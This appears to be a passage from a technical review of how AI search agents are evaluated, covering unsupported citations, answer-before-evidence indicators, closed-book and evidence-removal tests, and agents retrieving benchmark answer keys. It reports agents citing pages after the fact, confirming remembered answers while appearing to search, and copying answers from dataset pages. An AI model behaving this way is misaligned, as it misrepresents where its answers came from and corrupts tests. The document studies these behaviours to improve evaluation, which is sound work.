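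*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited public search and research tools on 303 questions, 168 of them on debated issues. A judge model compared each statement in an answer with every source the tool listed. A statement counted as unsupported if it was relevant to the question and none of those sources supported it.

In August 2025, the rate of unsupported statements was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep-research mode, 58.9% for GPT-5's ordinary web search, 53.6% for Gemini's deep-research mode and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Tools that listed more sources did not consistently have lower rates. YouChat's research mode, for example, listed 57 sources on average, but 74.6% of its relevant statements were unsupported.

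The highest rates of unsupported statements should be treated with caution. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements, and the judge considered about seven of them relevant. An unsupported rate of 97.5% means that almost none of those seven had support. But the same table implies about six citations per answer, of which 58%, or between three and four, were accurate. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements marked irrelevant, a category meant mainly for introductions and closing remarks.

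The measurement has other weaknesses. About 15% of the links failed to load, often because of a paywall, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported. The judge's decisions were compared with human labels on only 100 of the audit's roughly 80,000 checks, and the correlation was 0.62. In a later version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues say they interpret the results descriptively and don't treat the judge's output as ground truth.

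### Unsupported, false and contradicted claims

Neither audit shows how many of the unsupported claims were false. Suppose that an agent retrieved only the results from the altered Abkhazia run, which say that Gunba entered Abkhazian State University in 1998 and never mention Saratov. It could then make three kinds of unsupported claim:

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsupported but true | Gunba graduated from the agrarian university in Saratov. |
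| Unsupported and false | Gunba graduated from an agrarian university in Moscow. |
| Contradicted by the source | Gunba entered Abkhazian State University in 1999. |

People often call all of these hallucinations, but they cause different problems. The false claim misleads the user. The true one doesn't, but it makes the agent look better at searching than it is. The contradicted claim shows that the agent misread or overrode its evidence, although the claim could still be true if the source is wrong.

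DeepHalluBench and DeepTRACE both check only whether a source supports the claim, so they can't distinguish these cases. DeepHalluBench also merged "refuted" with "not enough information" when testing its pipeline, because people often disagree about which of the two applies.

An evaluator can tell whether an unsupported final answer to a closed-ended question is right by comparing it with the reference answer. Intermediate claims rarely have a reference, so the evaluator has to look outside the trajectory to find out whether they are true.

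A claim can be supported by its cited source and still be false because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They check claims against the wider literature and separate "inconclusive" claims from "contradictory" ones. This is a better test of a report's accuracy, but it can't show whether the answer came from the pages the agent retrieved.

### What still needs a person

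A judge can produce a nearly correct score while accepting many bad trajectories. Suppose that 850 of 1,000 correct answers are derivable, and that the judge accepts 95% of those and 30% of the rest. It will accept about 853 answers, close to the true count of 850, even though it accepts 45 of the 150 that aren't derivable and rejects about 43 that are. As with judges that compare answers, people need to mark a random sample so that the developer can estimate both error rates.

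Adding more judges doesn't remove the need for human-labelled examples. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that averaging judges with different standards doesn't show which standard is right, and that only human-labelled examples can. Judges can also share a bias. On the disputed pairs from the TREC comparison, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the original human judges.

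A person should review some trajectories even if they are not in the sample, including any that the judge marks partly derivable and any in which the pages conflict or contain a rival answer. Evidence in tables also needs care. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces errors to individual agents within a research system, excludes table cells from its main analysis.

Disagreement between the two automatic methods is another good reason for a human check. If a reader reaches the reference answer but the judge finds no passage that supports it, the reader may have recalled the answer from memory. If the judge finds support for every step but the reader fails, the passages may not fit together, or the reader may be too weak to combine them. A person can usually settle either case from the quoted passages and the text around them, without reading the whole trajectory.

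## Telling discovery from confirmation by the order of events

An agent that remembers the answer and then finds a page confirming it can pass both stages of the check. The trajectory records the order of events, so it sometimes shows that the agent had the answer first, which the retrieved text doesn't show. If the agent wrote the answer before any page supplied it, the answer came from somewhere else.

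### When the answer first appears

Deng and colleagues base three measures on this idea and calculate them for successful trajectories. Solving cost is the number of retrieval calls, counting each call separately even if the agent sends several at once. Answer hit time is the first round in which the reference answer, or a recognised variant of it, appears anywhere in the record. A round is one turn of the agent together with the calls it makes in that turn, and anything the agent writes before its first retrieval belongs to round 0. If T_model is the first round with the answer in the model's visible text, and T_tool the first with the answer in retrieved text, then

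hit time = min{T_model, T_tool}.

The answer-before-evidence indicator is 1 if the answer appears in the model's text before it appears in retrieved text, and 0 otherwise. It uses the exact order of events rather than the rounds in which they occur, because an agent can write "probably Saratov", search, and receive the answer in the results, all within one round. An answer that never appears in retrieved text counts as arriving there infinitely late, so the indicator is also 1 when an agent gives a correct answer without finding any support.

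Here is an invented run on the Abkhazia question:

| Round | Event | Contains the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent writes that the president is probably Badra Gunba, who it thinks studied at the agrarian university in Saratov. | Yes, from the model |
| 1 | It searches for "Badra Gunba Saratov agrarian university". | Yes, from the model |
| 1 | A biography in the results confirms the Saratov degree. | Yes, from a page |
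| 2 | It searches for the result of the 2025 election. | No |
| 2 | A news item names Gunba as the winner. | No |
| 3 | It answers "Saratov State Agrarian University". | Yes |

The solving cost is 2, the hit time is 0 and the indicator is 1. The run that Qin and colleagues print also has two searches and the same answer, but Saratov first appears in the results of the second search, so the hit time is 2 and the indicator is 0.

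### Checking the indicator against people

String-matching software can make mistakes, so Deng and colleagues had three annotators with graduate research training read 200 trajectories, half of them flagged (an indicator of 1). Without knowing which were flagged, the annotators judged whether the model had proposed the correct answer before retrieved text supported it, and rejected cases where the evidence came first or the software had matched the wrong thing. They found the behaviour in 89.0% of the flagged trajectories and 3.0% of the unflagged ones.

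With 100 trajectories in each group, the 95% intervals are about 81% to 94% and about 1% to 8%. The indicator is therefore good at detecting when a model visibly names an answer early. But the annotators read the same visible record as the software, so the comparison doesn't show whether the indicator detects answers that a model already had but didn't write out.

### Long searches with early answers

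A long search doesn't necessarily mean that the answer was hard to find. Deng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt 200 questions from OpenSeeker, an open dataset for training search agents. Its successful runs averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, but the answer first appeared at round 2.5 on average. A round can contain several calls, so the two figures aren't in the same unit. Even so, most of the searching almost certainly came after the answer first appeared.

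The indicator flagged 20.0% of these runs. If the validation rates carried over to them, the true share would be

0.2 × 0.89 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.202,

or about 20%, because the false flags and the missed cases nearly cancel out. The missed cases would make up 0.024 of that 0.202, so roughly 12% of the true cases would carry no flag. This last estimate rests on just three trajectories out of 100, and the interval around them allows anything from about 4% to 28%.

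Memory therefore explains only some of the early answers. In the other four-fifths of the runs, the answer appeared in retrieved text before the model named it, presumably because an early query happened to return a page containing it.

Early answers were more common in longer searches when Deng and colleagues compared three sets of trajectories drawn from six open datasets. The sets averaged 30, 65 and 100 calls, and their flagged shares were 8.7%, 13.4% and 16.1%. In a set of FORT trajectories that also averaged 100 calls, the flagged share was 9.2%, and the answer first appeared at round 18.9 instead of 10.7.

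The flagged share also depends on the model. On the same OpenSeeker questions, the weaker Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 84.7 calls, the answer first appeared at round 9.3 on average, and the indicator flagged 31.9% of its successes. One possible reason is that the measures leave out failed runs. A weaker searcher may fail on most questions for which it has no initial idea of the answer, so a larger share of its successes would involve early guesses. A flagged share describes one model on one set of questions, so a developer shouldn't quote it as a property of the model or the questions alone.

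The same caution applies to short runs. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that agents finished a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few turns, and that this cluster largely disappeared on the paper's own recent questions. It interprets the short runs as quick confirmation of remembered answers. Some probably are, but the OpenSeeker figures suggest that others come from questions that one good query can answer.

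### Where each query comes from

The indicator tracks only the final answer. Suppose the agent in the invented run had remembered who won the election but not where Gunba studied. It could have started by searching for "Badra Gunba university education", skipping half of the intended search, and the indicator would still have been 0.

*LiveBrowseComp* traced every query that agents issued on BrowseComp-Plus. It classifies a query as model-originated if its key information first appears in the model's reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if that information first appears in retrieved results. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated. The share passed 60% in later rounds, when the agents had the most retrieved text to draw on.

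The researchers also measured how often agents used the supporting evidence they retrieved, counting it as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rates were 24.7% for GLM 5.1, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers conclude that agents mostly search to support their own ideas and often ignore what they find.

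The figures show that models supply many of the ideas they search for. A query built on a wrong guess also counts as model-originated, so the figures don't measure how often those ideas were correct. The paper also reports no human check of the tracing, although deciding which part of a query is its "key information" takes judgement.

The low rate of evidence use may partly reflect repetition. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, which used the same benchmark, reports that in 20% to 29% of search episodes, the only supporting documents the agent retrieved were ones it had already retrieved, while in 6% to 23% it retrieved a new one. An agent has little reason to discuss the same document again. If the *LiveBrowseComp* count includes such repeats, it overstates how careless agents are.

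*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces queries in more detail. It turns each trajectory into a graph with every query as a node. Each query has links from the sources of its content, which may be the question, the results of earlier queries, or a "prior knowledge" node for anything that neither explains. Software extracts the queries and results, and a language model then infers the links one query at a time. Against 100 human-annotated graphs, the links reached an F1 score of 86.0%, which combines the share of predicted links that are right with the share of true links found. This score covers every kind of link, so the method could be better or worse at identifying prior knowledge in particular.

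In such a graph, a remembered election winner would appear as a link from prior knowledge to the first query. The summary scores would reflect that link only for some questions. For questions that an agent must solve in sequence, Sang and colleagues count prior knowledge only if it enters the final answer without retrieved support. The invented run would pass, because the agent found a supporting page. For questions whose clues an agent can check in any order, they count the queries that led to the answer and used unsupported information, which would include the invented run's first query.

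Comparing words takes less work. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) measures the share of new words in a query that also occur in text retrieved earlier, without assuming that the agent used that text. In the run that Qin and colleagues print, the name in the second query occurs in the first set of results, but it would occur there even if the model had already known the winner, so the match doesn't show that the agent took the name from the results.

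### Hypotheses are part of good research

A person researching a hard question also starts from guesses. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled each query in BrowseComp runs by whether it investigated a concrete candidate, and measured how often the agent changed direction. Agents did best when they often investigated candidates and often changed direction. They succeeded only 25% of the time when they investigated candidates often but rarely changed direction, and 26% when they changed direction often but investigated few candidates.

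Zhou and colleagues then built a system that proposes up to five hypotheses, searches each one separately and compares the evidence before answering. On a small subset of BrowseComp, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%. Most of the gain seems to come from making several attempts, because choosing the most confident answer from five ordinary runs gave 58.3%. But the hypothesis system made about 29% fewer tool calls than five full runs, so starting from guesses at least did no harm.

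Two runs in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* show how guesses can help or mislead. The question describes a state through clues about its capital's buildings, its population growth and its governor's marriage, and the answer is a bird. Kimi K2.6 tested one state after another against the clues and arrived at Idaho and the Mountain Bluebird. It found the answer by elimination, even though many of its queries must have begun with names the model supplied. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and explained away every clue that didn't fit.

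Elimination can also make the answer-before-evidence indicator misleading. If the question had asked for the state itself, an agent that listed ten states before searching might have included Idaho by chance. The indicator would be 1, and annotators would probably confirm it, even though the agent had not identified the right state. To find remembered answers, a developer should separate runs where the model named one candidate from runs where it listed many.

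The same study offers some evidence that agents depend on what they retrieve. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document sufficient to give the answer and others did not. Those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the rest only 2.2%, so answering purely from memory was rare on these questions. But an agent can find the document by putting a suspected answer in its query, and the study can't separate skill at writing queries from prior knowledge, a limitation noted in the paper. The 366 questions may also leave out the most familiar ones, because if all the agents knew an answer, they could all have found the document, and the question would not be in this set.

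### What the record leaves out

An indicator of 0 doesn't prove discovery, since a model may recall the answer without writing it down. The reasoning it does write may also not be what produced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes in its review of earlier research that models rely heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and add it afterwards in others.

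Some products also hide part of the reasoning, so the software can check only the queries and the final answer and will find fewer early guesses. A model that shows all its reasoning would therefore look more dependent on memory when compared with such a product.

String matching can flag runs wrongly and can also miss guesses from memory. If an agent read only the Saratov university's new name and answered with the old one, software without both names on its list would flag the run even though the evidence came first. It would also flag a run whose answer the agent had to calculate, such as a count of publications, if that answer never appeared in any page. A year or a small number can turn up by chance in an irrelevant result, and the software would then fail to flag a later guess from memory.

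A language model that compares meanings can catch some of these errors. Deng and colleagues used GPT-5.5 this way in a separate analysis of 400 trajectories.

A developer could try to expose silent recall by asking the agent for its best guess before it searches. But this may change the run, since Ganguly found that a wrong guess already in the conversation could lower accuracy even when the right evidence followed. It is safer to collect the guess in a separate conversation.

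### Citations added after the fact

A page cited in an agent's answer may not be where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped to cause the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany might read "Berlin" in a document and cite it, or it might already know the answer and then look for a document to cite. The output is the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second behaviour "post-rationalization".

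Researchers tested whether Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations, would cite a passage because it contained a phrase from an answer the model had already given. The model first answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from the answer into a passage it had not come from and asked the question again. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

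Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to measure how often a model would cite the passage without the planted words. The control rate is 100% if the answer already cites the passage for something else and any citation in the answer counts. A high raw rate for such passages may therefore reflect only how they were selected. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the same claim, the planted words accounted for 11% to 20%.

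In their main test, Khan and Bhuyan added four words of the answer to a retrieved passage that the model, Qwen2.5-7B, had not cited. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added the words to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still there. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model cited the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 claims, or about 13%. On a fourth set, which used other web text, the rate was 2.9%.

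Three search agents other researchers had trained from the same model did no better, and one, R-Search, was 3.0 points worse on the fourth set. Their training rewarded correct answers but not citing the right source. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. But it gave the agents fixed passages, so they might cite differently when they run their own searches.

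These results show that citations don't reliably record where an answer came from, but they don't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have read about Ledger in the right article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also note that the altered passage contained the claim's words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to use the passages. A citation therefore can't replace the order of events in a search trajectory, since the agent may have looked up the cited page after settling on the answer.

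### When confirmation matters

Confirming a remembered answer is fine for a user who only wants the answer, as long as the agent will change it if the evidence contradicts it. GLM 5.1 was also searching for confirmation when it settled on Uttarakhand.

An agent that names the answer before finding it in a retrieved page spoils a test of search, so a developer can at least report those successes separately. Excluding them lowers the share of questions solved from 64.2% to 56.0% with FORT's full pipeline, and from 92.0% to 68.0% without its six controls, which narrows the gap between the two versions from 28 points to 12.

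The lower figures don't measure how the agent would score without its memory, because it might have found some of the flagged answers anyway and may have recalled some of the unflagged ones without saying so.

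## Taking away search or the evidence

A trajectory shows what an agent did, but not what it would have answered without its search results. A developer can find that out by asking the same questions again with the search tools removed, the supporting documents removed, or a fact in those documents changed. These tests work better for a set of questions than for a single answer, because a model's answers vary between runs.

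### Removing the search tools

The pilot study in *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models without any tools on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) and GAIA (tasks for a general assistant). Across the 24 model-benchmark pairs, pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

On BrowseComp, two of the models reached similar scores with tools from very different starting points:

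| Model | Closed-book | Gain from tools | With tools | Closed-book score as a share of score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.5 points | 73.0% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 49.4 points | 69.8% | 29% |

The last column doesn't measure the share of successes that came from memory, because the two scores come from separate runs and a model may answer a question closed-book but miss it when it searches. For MiniMax M2.5, the questions it solved in both runs could make up anywhere from 17.5% to 44.5% of the benchmark, or between 24% and 61% of the questions it solved with tools. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that share of the questions solved with tools could be anywhere from 0% to 29%.

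Even when a question is in both sets, the agent may have found the answer by searching, without using what it knew. Memory can also help with questions that a model fails closed-book, because remembering one intermediate fact, such as who won the Abkhazian election, can save a search.

The gain from tools is easier to interpret. At least 28.5% of the BrowseComp questions must be ones that MiniMax M2.5 solved with tools but failed in all four closed-book attempts. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figure is at least 49.4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added only 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi-K2.6, so a high score there is a poor measure of search ability.

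The closed-book scores also depend on the set-up. The researchers prompted the models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, and pass@4 gives credit if any of four guesses is right. They turned reasoning off for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, set it to high for Seed 2.0, and left it uncontrolled for MiniMax M2.5. These different reasoning settings may explain some of the 24-point gap between MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

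Pang and colleagues tested models on BrowseComp in a single turn, with no access to the web or local files. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions. Open-weight models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, averaged 1.5%.

These figures don't show that GPT-5.5 knows fewer answers than MiniMax M2.5. Pang and colleagues don't say how many attempts each model had. If each had only one, the fair comparison is between GPT-5.5's score and MiniMax M2.5's avg@4, which could be anywhere from about 11% to 44.5%, depending on how often it repeated its correct answers. The prompts and reasoning settings may also differ.

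Comparing models within Pang and colleagues' test is more useful. If a model answers only 1.5% of the questions closed-book, answering entirely from memory can explain very little of a high score with search. It could explain much more of GPT-5.5's score. The test doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 memorized benchmark answers or worked them out from broad general knowledge, and Pang and colleagues note that models' knowledge is getting broader.

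### Removing the supporting documents

In an evidence-blocked test, the agent can still search, but the collection it searches no longer contains the documents that support the answer. The test needs a fixed collection because nobody can remove every such page from the live web.

BrowseComp-Plus provides one, with 830 questions and 100,195 documents. On average, each question has 6.1 documents that people verified as supporting its clues, and 2.9 "gold" documents that contain the final answer. It also has about 76 "hard negatives", which look relevant but are meant to be unhelpful. To collect these, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then gathered the Google results for those queries.

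Chen and colleagues also ran the opposite test, giving models all the supporting documents for each question. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.49% correctly, compared with 14.58% when it searched the collection with BM25, a standard keyword method. Annotators reviewed the questions it still missed and confirmed that the documents contained enough information to answer them.

The *LiveBrowseComp* researchers removed these documents and left only the irrelevant ones and the hard negatives. All six models did worse with this search tool than with no tools:

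| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | Evidence-blocked pass@4 | Blocked score as a share of closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 35% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 40% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 31% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | 24% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's closed-book score is 22.5% here and 20.4% in the earlier comparison, perhaps because BrowseComp-Plus contains only part of BrowseComp.

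The researchers see this as further evidence that agents search mainly for confirmation and struggle when they don't find it. They think a robust agent would keep a plausible answer even when its search finds no support.

However, an agent that answers only from evidence should also score close to zero here. Suppose a model remembers that Gunba studied in Saratov. It will say so in a closed-book test that tells it to guess. If the Saratov snippets are missing, an agent that reports only what its sources support will decline to answer, and so will an agent that searches to confirm its memory and drops the answer when no page supports it. The low blocked scores show that the models dropped most of their remembered answers when searches found no support, but not which of these two agents the models resemble.

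Different instructions may account for part of the fall. The default search prompt included instructions to cross-check sources and avoid "unsupported speculation", while the closed-book prompt included an instruction to guess. A fairer comparison would use the same instruction about guessing in both tests.

The remaining documents can also mislead an agent, whether or not it remembers anything, because the hard negatives match parts of the question and can suggest a wrong candidate. *LiveBrowseComp* reports only how many answers were correct, which doesn't distinguish an agent that declined to answer from one that was misled.

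*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) did separate these outcomes. It replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query, and in one condition every document was irrelevant. All the agents lost accuracy in that condition. Search-R1, a small open agent, gave wrong answers in 79.2% of runs, up from 19.5% with good documents, while agents based on GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer or used up their search budget. Search-R1 would therefore have misled its users far more often.

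Correct answers that a model still gives after blocking are a clearer sign of memory. Models average about 51 of these (6.2% of 830 questions), ranging from 19 for Kimi-K2.6 to 78 for GLM 5.1. Some may be lucky guesses, and others may come from documents that the researchers should have removed, because Chen and colleagues describe human checks of the supporting documents but not of the hard negatives. A person could read these few dozen trajectories per model to look for support that the filter missed.

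Counting the answers that survive blocking gives only a lower bound on how often the agent relies on memory. An agent may recall an answer and find a page that confirms it in an ordinary run, but drop the same answer when that page is blocked. To find these cases, a developer could end each blocked run by asking the model for both the answer that the evidence supports, if any, and its best guess. If the model declines to give a supported answer but guesses correctly, it probably had the answer in memory but required evidence before giving it.

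### When searching loses a known answer

Agents searching the live web can also get questions wrong that they answer correctly without retrieval, as Gemini-2.5-Pro did on InfoDeepSeek. Xi and colleagues call this "retrieval interference". The interference rate is the share of the questions a model answers correctly without retrieval that it gets wrong with retrieval. The table gives the rates for agents that used DuckDuckGo and could take up to five steps. The last column gives the smallest whole numbers that produce each rate.

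| Model | Interference rate | Smallest possible counts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 100% | – |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 88.89% | 8 of 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.50% | 7 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.21% | 16 of 19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.97% | 20 of 29 |
| GPT-4o | 61.54% | 8 of 13 |
| o3-mini | 61.11% | 11 of 18 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.34% | 35 of 58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.33% | 7 of 12 |
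| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.13% | 17 of 32 |

The paper's text gives a range of 40% to 80%, but the rates in its appendix range from 42% to 100%. Many of these rates are probably based on fewer than 20 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

Unlike the search prompt in *LiveBrowseComp*, the prompt for the final answer told models to use their own knowledge as well as the web pages, so an instruction to rely on evidence can't explain these losses. Distracting pages are a plausible cause, and the rates were lower with better search engines. With Yahoo instead of DuckDuckGo, the rate fell from 84.21% to 42.11% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 68.97% to 42.31% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. But a better search engine also helps an agent find the answer again, so a lower rate doesn't prove that the agent was less distracted.

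Chance may explain some of the interference. If a model recalls an answer in only half of its attempts, it will lose that answer half the time on a second attempt, even without searching. The published rates show signs of such variation. DeepSeek-V3's rates with DuckDuckGo and Google were 84.21% and 53.33%, and no single number of known questions up to 245 can produce both percentages. The set of "known" questions must have changed, although the choice of search engine shouldn't affect what a model can answer without searching. A second closed-book run would show how many answers the model loses by chance, and only losses above that level should count as interference.

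Xi and colleagues suggest reducing interference by making models more confident in their own correct knowledge. This could help users, but it would make a benchmark score less informative about search, because more of the correct answers would come from memory.

### Deleting one document at a time

A developer can also test whether a particular document affected a run. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted one document that an agent had read, kept everything before that point, and replayed the rest of the run. They used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark of Wikipedia questions that usually require combining several passages. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B and could search up to four times.

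Across 23,322 deletions, the median effect was zero on the answer, the next query's results and the number of turns. Deleting a page that contains the answer can have no effect if the agent learned the answer in training or has read it elsewhere.

Other pages matter even though they don't contain the answer. One question asked for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first passage named Linda Lingle but not her party, so a reader given only that passage could not answer the question. The agent still needed the passage to get her name for the next query. In the Abkhazia run, the news item about the election serves the same purpose.

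Deleting one document is a weak test of whether an agent derived its answer from the retrieved text. Two snippets in the Abkhazia run report the Saratov degree, so deleting only one would probably not change the answer, even if the agent had relied on them completely. The developer would have to delete both, along with any other text that reveals the answer. Replaying each run several times would also help, since a model can give different answers even with fixed settings.

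### Changing a fact in the pages

An agent can decline to answer if the evidence is missing. If the developer instead changes a fact in the retrieved text, the text supports a different answer, and the agent's reply shows whether it followed the text.

For the Abkhazia question, a developer could replace "Saratov" with "Volgograd" throughout the results, including the snippet that gives the university's present name. An agent that answers "Volgograd" has followed the text, while one that still answers "Saratov" has probably used its memory, because no retrieved page contains that answer. The agent might also report that the pages conflict with what it remembers, which would help a user most.

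An answer of "Volgograd" doesn't prove that the agent searched without using its memory. It may have first searched for "Badra Gunba Saratov" and switched to "Volgograd" after reading the results, so the developer still needs to look at the queries.

Many studies of altered evidence give the model a fixed passage and leave out the search. *FIDES* (2026) explains that if the passage stays fixed apart from one controlled edit, a poor search can't explain why the model ignores the evidence. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment that replaced the answer in supporting passages and found that models tended to give the answer they had memorized. It also describes later work that used real documents to correct a model's outdated knowledge. Failures to update were less common than the earlier results had suggested, but they became more common when the model's own wrong answer also appeared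 in the text.

The edit has to change the answer without making the passage incoherent. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces one claim with another of the same type, so that exactly one new answer follows, and keeps the title and unrelated text. Of 7,276 cases, 5,169 (71%) produced an edit that passed automatic checks. The remaining cases may differ from these, so a developer should report how many questions were excluded.

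A model may also change its answer just because the wording changes. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) therefore includes paraphrases, which should leave the answer unchanged, and reports a success rate of 92.21% on them. The failures give a rough idea of how often an answer goes wrong when the facts stay the same. Ganguly used a similar control when adding evidence, starting some runs with a decisive passage and others with a neutral one.

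It also helps to report accuracy on the original text separately from the response to the edited text, as *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) does. A model that has memorized all the answers could score perfectly on the original passages and ignore every edit.

### What agents do when every page is false

*DeepStress* comes closest to testing complete search runs with altered evidence. Rousseau and colleagues tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. In the harshest condition, the simulator was instructed to put severe factual errors into every document it returned.

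GPT-5-mini, at medium reasoning, still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and every system answered at least 10%. On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy fell almost to zero. Tests with no search or documents showed the same pattern, so memory is the most likely source of the correct HotpotQA answers. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses HotpotQA to evaluate search agents should also run a closed-book test.

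One proposed explanation for the BrowseComp-Plus result is that its documents are too recent for current models to know. That may be true of the mostly small models tested, but larger models answered many of the same questions in *LiveBrowseComp*'s closed-book tests.

Some of the correct answers could have come from the false documents. The simulator had to introduce errors but didn't have to replace the answer with a particular alternative, so a document could be wrong in several places and still contain the correct answer. Annotators who checked the claims in 50 documents agreed that the false ones were false in 30 of 31 judgements, but they did not check whether the correct answer had been removed.

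The false documents also didn't have to agree, so an agent that searched several times might find contradictions and sensibly answer from memory. More agents would probably accept a wrong answer if every page gave the same one, as in the Volgograd example. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers in this condition may show either that the agent is robust or that the benchmark has leaked into its training data.

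False documents on the right subject can cause more wrong answers than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, gave wrong answers in 59.1% of runs when the documents were false and 33.8% when they were irrelevant. An altered-evidence test and an evidence-blocked test can therefore give different results for the same agent.

*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) tests whether agents follow evidence, without planting false facts. It uses questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly before searching, drawn from BrowseComp and two other benchmarks. The agent can succeed only by giving up its remembered answer, and following the evidence leads it to the correct one. The study compares these questions with others on which the model was confidently right or had no strong belief, which helps separate reluctance to change an answer from general difficulty with the task.

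## When the retrieved page is the benchmark's own answer key

Suppose an agent pastes the Abkhazia question into a search engine, finds a dataset page that prints the question beside "Saratov State Agrarian University", and gives that answer. The run passes the first stage because the answer matches the reference, and the second because a reader with only that page could reach it. The order of events also looks right, because the answer appeared in retrieved text before the agent named it. If the model didn't already know the answer, a closed-book test wouldn't flag the run either.

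A checker therefore has to identify what kind of page supplied the answer. A biography of Gunba is evidence about Gunba, but a dataset record, a paper's appendix or another agent's log that presents the question as a test item only shows what the question's writers put down as the answer. If the retrieved text includes such a page, the checker can remove it and grade the trajectory again. If the remaining text still yields the answer, the trajectory counts as derivable. If not, the checker should record that the answer came only from an answer key, because in a set like APTBench's, that trajectory would become an item that tests copying.

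### The first measurements

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three question sets and looked for runs in which an agent retrieved a copy of the set from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those in SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% of attempts at GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In one run, the agent gave the answer listed on the page instead of the one it had calculated.

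On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent was over 20 points more accurate on the questions for which it had found a copy. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which would lower the score for the whole exam by about half a point at most. On GPQA, agents did no better overall on questions for which they had found a copy than on other questions.

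The crude detector flagged any address that contained both "huggingface" and a short form of the benchmark's name, and ignored every other site. For Humanity's Last Exam the short form was "hle", which also occurs in "athlete", and the printed code would miss "HLE" in capitals. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in these tests, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

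### Three kinds of leak

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separate leaks by how much they give away:

| Type | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address points to a benchmark or to a site that hosts exam questions | Patterns matched against the address |
| Question context | The question's wording, or the passage it was written from, without the answer | The longest stretch of text shared with the question, divided by the question's length |
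| Explicit answer | The question together with its answer | A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, looks for long stretches of the exact wording paired with the reference answer |

The metadata patterns flag many harmless pages. They include all of GitHub and the words "question", "quiz" and "test", and "test" also occurs in "latest". On MedXpertQA, a set of 2,450 specialist medical questions, 994 questions triggered a metadata flag but only 23 had an explicit answer leak.

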